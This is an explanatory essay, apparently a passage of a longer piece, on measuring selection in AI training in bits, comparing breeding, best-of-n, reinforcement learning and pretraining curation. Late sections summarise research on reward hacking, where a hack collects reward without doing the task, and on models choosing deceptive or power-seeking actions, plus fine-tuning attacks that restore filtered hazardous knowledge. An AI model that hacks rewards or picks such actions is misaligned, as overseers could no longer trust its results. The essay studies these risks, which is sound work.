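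Some genes can also affect a trait only in combination with others, so selection on one set can expose useful variation in another. Crosses between the high-oil and low-oil strains had less oil than the average of their parents, which is evidence of such interactions. Mutation may have helped as well. *Standing variation and new mutations both contribute to a fast response* describes selection for flowering time in highly inbred maize, where new mutations probably kept the response going. Farming methods also affected protein, whose gain per generation in the high-protein strain rose from 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points after the breeders added nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53.

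The heritability of oil content fell from 0.50 in the first nine generations to 0.08 in generations 59 to 88. Yet the gain per generation in the high-oil strain fell only from 0.22 to 0.16 percentage points, partly because its ears became more varied. In a line of models where the winners are copied exactly, the spread of scores shrinks instead.

Selection also had side effects. In the high-oil strain, starch fell from 43.5% to 33.6% as oil rose from 16.1% to 22.4%. Protein rose from 10.9% to about 15% in both the high-oil and low-oil strains, so the direction of selection can't explain that rise. A breeder with only the high-oil strain might have attributed it to selection for oil.

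### Foxes since 1959

The geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia in 1959, with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that about 5% of males and 20% of females bred in each generation, which corresponds to 4.3 bits of selection on males and 2.3 bits on females. Each parent contributes half the genes, so the average is 3.3 bits per generation. *Human Social Evolution* gives a consistent figure, with about 10% of foxes selected, or 3.3 bits.

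Most of the founders were aggressive or fearful towards people. Their descendants seek human contact and play with people as puppies do. Researchers also reported floppy ears, curly tails, shorter snouts and less seasonal mating, although the breeders had selected only for behaviour.

The foxes' behaviour changed quickly in the first ten generations. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* takes this as strong evidence that the founders already carried the necessary variation, and attributes the later response to the breeders' efforts to avoid inbreeding. It describes the tame population as a closed line that now has about 300 breeding animals. The skull study instead describes periodic crosses with foxes from other farms, which would have brought in new variation.

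The main criticism is that the experiment didn't start with wild foxes. The founders' ancestors had lived in captivity for about 50 years, and *Being a Dog* describes more than 50 generations of earlier selection for docility. *The taming of the neural crest* also stresses that the foxes were farmed, even though the experiment has shaped ideas about how domestication changes animals' bodies. The skull measurements support Lord and colleagues' argument that much of the bodily change came before 1959. Selection since then therefore can't account for the whole difference between a tame fox and a wild one. A founder model poses the same problem, because earlier training may already have favoured the trait that a developer filters for.

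### Where the comparison with models fails

Best-of-16 exerts 2.65 bits of selection, about as much as one generation of either breeding programme. A developer can also select much more strongly in a single round, because drawing more outputs requires only more computation, while a species can produce only a limited number of offspring.

But the bits of selection apply to different things in breeding and in filtering. A breeder who keeps a fox keeps its whole genome, with all the traits it influences, whereas a filter keeps one text from a model that also produced the rejected ones. Choosing among whole trained models, as Mao and colleagues did when they picked the best of 16 training runs, is closer to breeding.

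Inheritance also differs between foxes and models. A fox passes on half its genes whatever the breeder does, so breeders can measure heritability and use the breeder's equation to forecast the next few generations. A developer chooses how the next model learns, and a limit on the bits in the filtered outputs doesn't limit how much that model's dispositions can change. A model may also have abilities that rarely show in its outputs but that a little training can bring out, much as the moles have dormant instructions for eyes.

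Breeding populations and lines of language models differ most in how they regain variation. In sexual reproduction, recombination joins favourable variants from different parents in every generation, and mutation adds new ones. A model that exactly copies its own filtered outputs gains no variation from either source. The nearest equivalent is generalisation, since a model may combine steps it learned from separate outputs. Genes recombine by a fixed rule, but a developer has to test whether a model has learned to combine the steps.

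## Reinforcement learning measured in the same units

A breeder can select only once per generation, whereas a developer using reinforcement learning updates the model after every batch of outputs, often thousands of times in one run. Both reinforcement learning and best-of-n make high-scoring outputs more likely, so the KL divergence from the reference model can measure the effect of either. Ideally, the two methods give nearly the same results at a given KL divergence. In practice, they differ in how far they can move a model, how much of that movement raises the score, and how much information they get from the scorer.

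### The best trade-off between reward and distance

Developers often train a model to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

average reward − β · KL(new ‖ reference)

A larger β makes distance more expensive. Both terms are averages over the new model's outputs, so they combine into one:

average of { r(y) − β · log[ p_new(y) / p_reference(y) ] }

The reward r(y) equals β · log e^(r(y)/β), which turns the expression in braces into

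−β · log{ p_new(y) / [ p_reference(y) · e^(r(y)/β) ] }

The denominator is the reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β). These products don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution. It is the tilted distribution that soft best-of-n approaches as n grows. With p* as its name, the whole objective becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(new ‖ p*)

Training can't change the first term. The second is zero if the new model matches p* exactly and negative otherwise, so p* is the only optimum. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) derives the same solution for a developer who fixes a maximum KL divergence instead of a penalty. β then takes the value that makes the divergence equal to that maximum.

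Suppose 10% of a model's answers pass a test, and a pass earns a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, the optimum multiplies the odds of passing by e², or 7.4. The pass rate rises to 45%, and the shift is 0.59 bits. With β = 0.2, the optimum multiplies the odds by 148. The pass rate rises to 94%, and the shift is 2.82 bits.

The formula also shows how much reward a method loses by missing the optimum. If a method moves the model as far from the reference as p* does but produces a different distribution, its average reward is lower than that of p* by β times its KL divergence from p*. With normally distributed scores, best-of-16 gains 1.77 standard deviations, and the optimum at the same distance from the reference gains 1.92. The matching β is 0.52, so best-of-16 is only 0.41 bits from the optimum.

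### Why best-of-n comes so close

Best-of-n is itself the exact optimum for a particular reward. If the reward is log u, where u is an output's rank, and β is 1/(n−1), the optimum multiplies each output's probability by

e^((n−1) · log u) = u^(n−1)

The average of u^(n−1) over all ranks is 1/n, so rescaling it to average 1 gives n·u^(n−1), the selection weight under best-of-n. This reward penalizes bad outputs severely but hardly distinguishes between good ones. Moving from the middle of the ranking to the top adds 0.69 to log u, while moving from the bottom 0.5% to the middle adds 4.6.

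*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* shows when best-of-n is also the optimum for the scorer's own scores. For continuous scores, this happens only if there is a maximum score and outputs fall short of it by exponentially distributed amounts, because log u then increases linearly with the score. When a model has d equally likely outputs and the reward is log u, best-of-n differs from the optimum by about n/(8(n−2)d²) nats, or 0.00001 nats for best-of-16 with 100 outputs.

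For other rewards, best-of-n is only approximately optimal. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked which distribution has the highest win rate against the reference model at a given KL divergence. The win rate is the average rank, so this distribution is the optimum for a reward equal to u, with weights proportional to e^(c·u) for some constant c. The table compares three optima for normally distributed scores at 1.84 nats, the KL divergence of best-of-16.

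| Reward | Weight before rescaling | Win rate | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | e^(1.92 · score) | 91.2% | 1.92 |
| Log of rank (best-of-16) | u^15 | 94.12% | 1.77 |
| Rank | e^(17.0 · u) | 94.13% | 1.78 |

When n is large, most winning samples rank near the top, where log u is almost equal to u − 1, so rewarding either has nearly the same effect. Gui and colleagues found that best-of-n loses less than one percentage point of win rate even at n = 2, where the difference is greatest.

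When scores are normally distributed, no other method can gain much more than best-of-n at the same KL divergence, because best-of-n already gains more than 90% of Mroueh's upper bound of √(2·KL) standard deviations.

Yang and colleagues also show that the KL divergence between best-of-n and the optimum, divided by the number of tokens (words or parts of words), approaches zero as the text gets longer. They assume that the model picks every token independently, that the reward is a sum over tokens, and that n grows exponentially with length. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends this result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The result is limited because the total divergence could still grow with length and no developer can draw exponentially many samples. In simulations with over 1,000 possible outputs and random rewards,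 however, Yang and colleagues never found a divergence above 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000.

The value of β means little without the scale of the reward. Best-of-16 corresponds to β = 1/15 when the reward is log u, but to about 0.5 when it is a normally distributed score with a standard deviation of 1. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) gives an approximate formula for the second case, in which β falls roughly as 1/√(2·log n). Halving β therefore requires raising n to about the fourth power, for instance from 16 to 65,536.

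### Distance without a log n ceiling

One round of best-of-n can't move a model by more than log n nats, because every draw comes from the same reference model. A shift of 20 nats, or 29 bits, would take about 1.3 billion samples per prompt in one round. Reinforcement learning avoids this limit by drawing new outputs from the updated model at each step. Repeated filtering avoids it in the same way. If each model copies the winners exactly, 16 rounds of best-of-4 exceed 20 nats with 64 samples per prompt.

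In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, each step multiplies every output's probability by e^(η·r) and rescales, where η is a small step size. After T steps, the total factor is e^(η·T·r), which gives the optimum for β = 1/(η·T). If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the distance is (η·T)²/2 nats. With η = 0.1, it is 0.5 nats after 10 steps and about 20 after 64. The distance grows with the square of the number of steps, while the distance from best-of-n grows with the logarithm of the number of draws.

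A pass/fail reward should stop this growth, because the nearest distribution that always passes is log(1/p) nats away, where p is the pass rate. Real training can go further by narrowing the model to a few of the passing answers. Text typically has a surprisal of about 1 bit per token under a model, so training the model to give a single 500-token answer to a prompt could shift it by around 500 bits on that prompt. If half of the original answers passed, 1 bit of selection would have been enough.

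The KL divergence of a trained model is therefore a poor estimate of how much selection the reward exerted. The gain in reward gives a lower limit on that selection. If scores are normally distributed, a gain of g standard deviations requires a divergence of at least g²/2 nats. A model that gained 3 standard deviations with a divergence of 20 nats could have made the same gain with 4.5.

### Experiments at equal distance

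Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this difference at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an early study of how training against an imperfect scorer eventually makes outputs worse. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised GPT-3 models against these smaller models with either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

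With d as the square root of the KL divergence in nats, and a and b as constants fitted separately for each method, the gold reward followed

best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. This is stronger evidence for the curve than a good fit to existing data. The reinforcement learning curve can't hold for very small shifts, because its slope becomes infinite at zero.

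Both curves rise and then fall. The gain from best-of-n returns to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks, and the gain from reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. Reinforcement learning also needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to damage it, so best-of-n looked far more efficient at equal KL divergence.

Much of that contrast disappeared when Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal scores from the smaller reward model. Reinforcement learning at first gained less gold reward than best-of-n for a given score, but its gold reward later peaked higher. They concluded that KL divergence is unsuitable for comparing how much different methods optimise. Training can change a model in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting the reward.

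In their experiments, a KL penalty did not increase the gold reward reached at a given KL divergence. It acted like stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Larger reward models and more training data both helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

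Simple random error in the scorer can't explain the decline. If the score is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of every gain in score is a gain in gold reward, so the gold reward would keep rising however strong the selection. For it to fall, the errors must become larger or more common among the highest-scoring outputs.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the gold reward. The curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off but did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

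*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) is about how a developer should choose the maximum KL divergence. It treats the divergence at which the gold reward starts to fall as a function of the number of human comparisons used to train the scorer. A divergence that is safe with a scorer trained on 100,000 comparisons might therefore be too large with one trained on 5,000.

Models with the same win rate and a similar estimated KL divergence can behave differently. Gui and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to imitate best-of-8. Training on the winners alone brought only marginal improvement. Their method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst of the eight outputs and adjusts the relative probabilities of the best and worst to match best-of-8. Models trained with two standard preference methods, DPO and IPO, could reach a comparable win rate of about 85%, but their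 answers were nearly twice as long as before training. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these differences in length.

### Distance moved and information received

The distance a model moves is also a poor measure of how much it has learned about the scorer. Suppose a scorer always rewards one language, equally likely to be French or English. A single rewarded French answer identifies the language, which is 1 bit of information. But if the model originally wrote French once in 1,000 answers, always writing French is a shift of 10 bits on every prompt.

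A pass/fail reward carries at most 1 bit per episode (one complete attempt at a task), and it reaches that maximum only when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 90% it carries 0.47 bits, and at 1% only 0.08. Sixteen separate rewards can carry up to 16 bits, whereas choosing the best of 16 outputs carries at most 4. Reinforcement learning can therefore get more information than best-of-n from the same outputs, because it also uses the rewards for the outputs that best-of-n discards.

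John Schulman and colleagues used this count to predict how large a change to a model reinforcement learning requires. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), they argue as follows:

- In the usual algorithms, known as policy gradient methods, each update is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction shows how to make an output more likely, and it depends only on the model and the output.
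- Only the number, called the advantage, depends on the reward. It measures how much better the output scored than expected.
- The update can't contain more information about the reward than the advantage does. If the advantage has B possible values, that is at most log₂ B bits per episode, however large the model is.

They tested the prediction with LoRA, a technique that leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small add-on. For each weight matrix, the add-on is the product of two narrow matrices, whose width is called the rank. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, or 320,000 bits at 1 bit per attempt. The smallest LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has rank 1 and about 3 million parameters. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the add-on had ample room. Training it worked as well as training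 the whole model, as predicted.

By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million attempts, could learn at most about 5.3 million bits, or about 1 bit per attempt. Supervised training receives a signal from every token, so it can extract roughly 1,000 times as much information from attempts that are thousands of tokens long. Thinking Machines notes that the 1-bit limit applies to policy gradient methods, not to all reinforcement learning. An algorithm that also learned to predict the results of its actions could extract more. Policy gradient training can also fall short of the limit, since a model that never earns a reward learns nothing.

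#### Training 13 parameters

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reduced the add-on much further with a method called TinyLoRA. TinyLoRA finds the two strongest directions in each weight matrix, adds a combination of fixed random changes within those directions, and trains only the amount of each change. Many matrices can share the same trained amounts, so a single parameter can alter the whole model.

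Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on 7,500 grade-school maths problems, with four attempts per problem and three passes over the data. The reward depended only on whether the answer was exactly right. The table shows accuracy on separate test problems.

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives two figures for the model's initial accuracy. Its discussion of these results uses 76%, but its main table lists 88.2%, which comes from another group's evaluation. Training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning therefore raised accuracy by either 15 percentage points or about 3. If the higher baseline is correct, supervised training made the model worse. Reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised training is the same with either baseline.

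A second experiment used harder problems and reported the average over six mathematics tests.

| Trained parameters | Average score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 0% |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 100% |

Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each hold 208 bits. In the first experiment, that is less than 0.03 bits per training problem, so the add-on can't have memorised the answers. It must have learned something that applies to many problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions.

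They also suggest why supervised training needs more parameters. A worked solution doesn't indicate which of its features matter, so the model has to learn its wording along with its reasoning. In reinforcement learning, features unrelated to success appear in both rewarded and unrewarded attempts, so their effects tend to cancel out.

The comparison doesn't show whether reinforcement learning is better than filtering, because the supervised training didn't use the model's own selected outputs. The results also cover only mathematics and vary between models. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

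*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a speculative essay, states that filtering, in the form of repeated training on a model's own successful attempts, works less well than reinforcement learning, even though the selected texts provide a signal for every token. It attributes this to the ratio of signal to noise, because most of the signal from predicting every token concerns details that didn't affect success, whereas the reward concerns only success. Another possible reason is that reinforcement learning also makes failed attempts less likely and draws new attempts after each update.

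#### Small changes to the weights

Reinforcement learning also seems to change weights in a simple way when it trains the whole model. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) subtracted each model's original weights from its trained weights and kept only the strongest direction of change in each matrix. When they scaled this direction up to the size of the full change, it recovered about 99% of the trained model's reasoning performance on average. Supervised training and distillation did not show this pattern, and they changed the weights 10 to 100 times as much.

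The direction also changed almost linearly during training, so Cai and colleagues could extrapolate from early in a run. This shortened training by a factor of up to 2.5 while keeping more than 96% of the final performance.

These experiments measure changes in a model's parameters, not in its outputs. A single direction per matrix still involves thousands of numbers, and a small change in a large model's weights can greatly change what it writes. But the experiments support the conclusion that a scorer can change a model's behaviour considerably with little information, if the model can already produce the new behaviour.

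### Distance and forgetting

The optimum for a pass/fail reward keeps the relative probabilities of the passing answers, as repeated filtering does. Supervised training on a textbook's solutions can raise the pass rate just as much, but it can move the model much further from where it started, because it may replace the model's own methods, wording and layout with the textbook's.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes that this difference explains why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. Among models that had learned a new task equally well, those trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. The paper argues that reinforcement learning tends towards whichever of a task's many solutions is nearest to the original model, because it learns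 from outputs that the model already produces.

By this reasoning, training on a model's own filtered outputs should also cause little forgetting, since best-of-n also stays close to the reference model. Cai and colleagues suggest that forgetting may also be low because the weight changes are concentrated in a few directions. Both explanations could be true, but a developer who accepts the first would monitor the shift in outputs, while one who accepts the second would restrict how the weights change.

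### Does reinforcement learning only amplify?

If reinforcement learning only raises the probability of answers that the base model (the model before this training) already gives, best-of-n with enough draws could match it. Researchers test this by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem and counting the problems each solves at least once.

Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems on the first attempt, but that their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. To see how this can happen, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts. Training raises the success rate to 100% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 10% to 50%, but with 100 attempts the base model almost certainly solves both problems,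 while the trained model solves only one.

Support for the amplification view comes from experiments with models trained from scratch on fully open data, which let researchers check exactly what the pretraining data contained. Reinforcement learning consistently made one pattern from that data dominant. Models of different sizes settled on different patterns even with the same pretraining data. But training on easy questions also improved performance on harder ones, so reinforcement learning did more than make the models repeat rewarded answers.

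Liu and colleagues disputed the amplification view in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for much longer, on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that its base model failed in every attempt. The programming experiment in *The Verifier is the Curriculum* also conflicts with Yue and colleagues' result, since the trained model solved more test tasks than the original even when both had 32 attempts.

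The two sides disagree partly about what counts as already having an ability. A language model gives every text some probability, so strictly speaking no answer is new. But a test with 1,000 attempts will usually miss any solution that the base model finds less than once in several thousand attempts. If training makes such a solution common, it has applied more than 10 bits of selection, and best-of-n would need thousands of draws to match it. The practical difference is large whether researchers call this amplification or a new ability.

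Research in 2026 has shifted towards how far reinforcement learning can take a model from a given starting point. The success of training only 13 parameters suggests that the model already had most of the ability it needed for school mathematics. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, published in July 2026, argues that reinforcement learning can make only changes that need relatively few bits, and that it couldn't teach a model language from scratch. Developers therefore add a "mid-training" stage on examples similar to the target tasks, which raises the pass rate until there are enough successes to reward.

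These arguments concern what a model can learn from its own attempts at one set of tasks. As with repeated filtering, a long run that moves from easy tasks to harder ones can still go beyond what the base model would ever show in practice. To tell whether this has happened, researchers have to test the base model with many attempts at the hard tasks and check whether similar solutions were in its pretraining data.

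## Curating pretraining data measured in the same units

Developers start selecting before the first model in a lineage exists, when they choose the documents for pretraining. Most of this curation is threshold filtering, so keeping a fraction q of the documents applies log₂(1/q) bits of selection per document. Keeping 10% of a crawl (a collection of downloaded web pages) applies 3.3 bits, and removing 9% applies 0.14.

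### Keep rates in open datasets

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes three stages of curation. The developers used simple rules to filter out spam, repetition and languages other than English, then removed duplicates, and finally selected pages by topic and quality. The table lists these stages alongside figures from *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and two German projects: *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of academic websites, and *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small model for phones.

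| Source | Step | Documents before | Documents after | Bits per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | Simple rules | 252.6 billion | 38.8 billion | 2.70 |
| *Olmo 3* | Removing duplicates | 38.7 billion | 9.7 billion | 2.00 |
| *Olmo 3* | Topic and quality | 9.67 billion | 3.15 billion | 1.62 |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Removing exact duplicates | 245 billion | 97 billion | 1.34 |
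| *RefinedGAW* | Text extraction and minimum length | 1.88 billion | 786 million | 1.26 |
| *RefinedGAW* | Removing exact duplicates | 786 million | 111 million | 2.82 |
| *From Data to Device* | Keeping German | 2.30 billion | 19.2 million | 6.90 |
| *From Data to Device* | Other filters and duplicates | 19.2 million | 1.87 million | 3.36 |

The steps add up to 6.3 bits for *Olmo 3* and 10.3 for *From Data to Device*. The *Olmo 3* total is too low because the developers included some of the best pages several times. For example, dropping the worst 40% of pages applies 0.74 bits of selection. Also including the top 5% seven times, with one copy of everything in between, raises this to 1.24 bits.

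Much of the total isn't selection for quality. If every text on the web existed in four copies, keeping one of each would count as 2 bits per document but leave the mix of texts unchanged. Most of the German total comes from selecting for language. Filtering by a quality score can still add a lot. In *From Data to Device*, three possible cut-offs would keep 48%, 17% or 4% of the remaining words, which amounts to 1.1, 2.6 or 4.7 bits.

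Safety filters can be far weaker by this measure. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed 8.42% of pretraining documents to keep hazardous biology out of a model. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) removed 9.30% to keep out discussion of AI. These filters apply 0.13 and 0.14 bits of selection per document, respectively.

### Why a bit per document isn't a bit per output

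If one founder were trained on filtered data and another on all the data, and both matched the distribution of their training documents perfectly, the KL divergence of the first from the second would be log₂(1/q) when they wrote whole documents from scratch. But users supply the opening. The divergence is the sum of one part for the opening and another for the continuation given that opening. A language filter acts almost entirely on the opening. In the German example, it applies 6.9 bits per document but hardly changes how a German text continues.

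The KL divergence for a safety filter is an average over the documents that remain, so it doesn't include a topic that the filter has removed. You can't tell from a figure of 0.14 bits how the model will answer questions on that topic.

There are also far more documents than filtered prompts. At 6.3 bits each, 3.15 billion documents total about 20 billion bits, while best-of-16 on 10,000 prompts totals 26,500 bits. Few of the 20 billion bits bear on any one disposition, so the ratio between the totals doesn't indicate the relative effects of curation and filtering on behaviour.

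Filtering outputs shifts an existing model, whereas curation determines what the founder is, so measuring curation's effect requires a second founder trained on unfiltered data. Such comparisons usually involve few models because training takes so much compute. Each training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of high-end GPU time.

### How curation changes the cost of later selection

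The clearest link between the two kinds of bits is a behaviour's starting frequency. Suppose curation cuts a behaviour from 1 in 100 of the founder's outputs to 1 in 100,000.

| | Starting at 1 in 100 | Starting at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to make it universal | 6.6 | 16.6 |
| Average draws to find one example | 100 | 100,000 |
| Share after best-of-16, if favoured | 14.9% | 0.016% |

Bringing the behaviour back takes 10 more bits of selection, or 1,000 times as many samples. Five extra rounds of best-of-4 would supply those bits, but only if the behaviour appears in the first round's samples. In 40,000 outputs, a developer would expect to see 400 examples at the higher frequency, but would have a 67% chance of seeing none at the lower one.

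Curation can achieve this with little selection if the founder shows the behaviour about as often as its training data does and the classifier rarely misses. If the behaviour appears in 1% of documents, removing nearly all of them applies only 0.0145 bits per document. A thousandfold cut requires a classifier that misses no more than one in 1,000 of the documents that show the behaviour. A classifier that misses a tenth of them adds only 3.3 bits to the amount that later selection must apply, however many harmless documents it also removes.

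Careless curation likewise increases the selection needed to produce wanted behaviour. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that best-of-n and later training succeed only if the pretrained model already gives good responses enough probability. *Beam Model Technical Report* found that standard web filters, at their usual settings, removed a lot of good technical text, so the model's developers separated technical pages early and filtered them by different rules.

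### Geodesic's model of reward training

In 2026 Geodesic, the research group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, published a toy model of how starting frequencies steer reinforcement learning. A program chooses among three actions, and the probability p of each action is proportional to e^θ, where θ is an adjustable number. Each training step changes an action's θ in proportion to

p · (reward − average reward)

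If two actions have the same reward but one is twice as likely, it gets twice the increase because training samples it twice as often. Suppose that, of three actions, two always succeed and start at probabilities of 6% and 4%, while the third always fails. Without sampling noise, the two successful actions reach about 91.5% and 7.5% by the time the program succeeds 99% of the time, and their ratio keeps growing. Best-of-n would have kept the ratio at 3 to 2. With small random batches, the less likely action can still end up more likely if it is sampled early.

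Geodesic then gave the two actions different rewards. An honest attempt earns 0.8 on average because the program can solve only 80% of its tasks, while a hack that collects the reward without doing the task always earns 1. The program learns to hack if both actions start equally likely, but it learns the honest solution first if the hack starts rare enough.

That protection is temporary, because without sampling noise the action with the highest reward always becomes dominant eventually. Once the program is almost always honest, the odds of hacking grow at a rate proportional to the hack's probability, so a hack that is 1,000 times rarer takes about 1,000 times as long to spread. Good curation might delay that spread past the end of training, but the hack can still start spreading if it happens to appear in an early batch.

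The same mathematics applies to motives. A motive to help and a motive to get the reward may produce identical behavior in training. The reward then can't separate them, so which one spreads depends on how common each was at the start. The reward curves look the same either way, and the difference appears only in new situations.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) reports a version of this in a language model. Training on 13,506 transcripts first taught the model to behave like a mixture of 20 policies, each of which answered questions in three of six settings and refused in the rest. Reinforcement learning then made one policy dominant. Accuracy rose in the three settings where that policy answers and fell to zero in the other three.

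The researchers built the mixture deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary pretraining produces anything similar. Geodesic presents its model as an aid to intuition rather than proof, and notes that the exact dynamics depend on how the model turns θ into probabilities.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to make open-weight models safer. Anyone can download and retrain such a model, so its developer can't rely on refusals or on monitoring its users. The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Their strong filter removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms.

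For the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, they also tried a weaker filter that passed flagged documents to a classifier. The strong filter removed 9.36% of documents at this stage and the weaker one 4.96%, so the classifier rated nearly half of the documents that the strong filter removed as acceptable.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on biology questions that could serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard four-option test, so they also had the models rate each answer without seeing the others. On this version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their general knowledge was unaffected.

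In the main test, O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge as an attacker might, by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over about 10,000 steps. The models still resisted the attack, while defences added after pretraining failed with less than a tenth as much training. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid one of these defences, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. However, the attack on the filtered models took only 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a determined attacker could continue for much longer.

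The filtered models also did well when a passage containing the answer was placed before each question. A filter lowers the probability of an answer only when the prompt doesn't supply it, and a search tool can supply it without any selection or training. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the passage, but no combination of defences withstood both the passage and further training.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested finer filters, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and removed either whole documents or only the medical tokens within them. The largest model trained on document-filtered data predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute, and token filtering reduced that fraction to less than one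 7,000th. Both filters worked better on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found the same trend after removing viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences.

Rathi and Radford's best classifier still disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and a few additional random errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter cut-off can make up for a poor classifier, but it also makes the model worse at everything else. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

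*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression by alternating ordinary training on filtered data with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

### Changing how the data portrays AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether models learn how an AI behaves from what people write about AI. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on the same web text, apart from the material about AI. One model received the unfiltered text. For another, they removed documents about AI or sinister non-human minds. The last two received the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems chose the misaligned action in one model's documents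 and the aligned action in the other's.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of the questions, and the other 1,503 tested whether the effect generalised. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any further training.

| Pretraining data | Situations covered | Situations not covered |
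|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The effects are large for a language model but equivalent to only modest selection. If the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on every question, best-of-2 with a perfect scorer would reduce this to 20%, and best-of-3 to 9%. So adding aligned examples did as much as best-of-3, and removing discussion of AI did less than best-of-2. But the added documents changed the founder, so the improvement didn't require a scorer at the time of use, and it extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

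All four models then went through the same further training on conversations and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with aligned examples still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. When the aligned documents were added made little difference. Adding them only in the last 1% of pretraining gave 15.2% misaligned choices after further training, compared with 13.2% for adding them throughout.

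The comparison favours pretraining somewhat, because the safety examples in the later training mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, not the deception and power-seeking in the test. The study also used only one training run per condition and no reinforcement learning. Its test had models choose between two written options, which is weak evidence of what they would do with real tools.

Later experiments show when such effects last. Li, Wichers and colleagues (*Model Spec Midtraining*, 2026) trained models on documents about the principles the models were meant to hold, between pretraining and alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on those documents. As in Geodesic's model, the starting point determined which motive a model adopted when the later data fit more than one.

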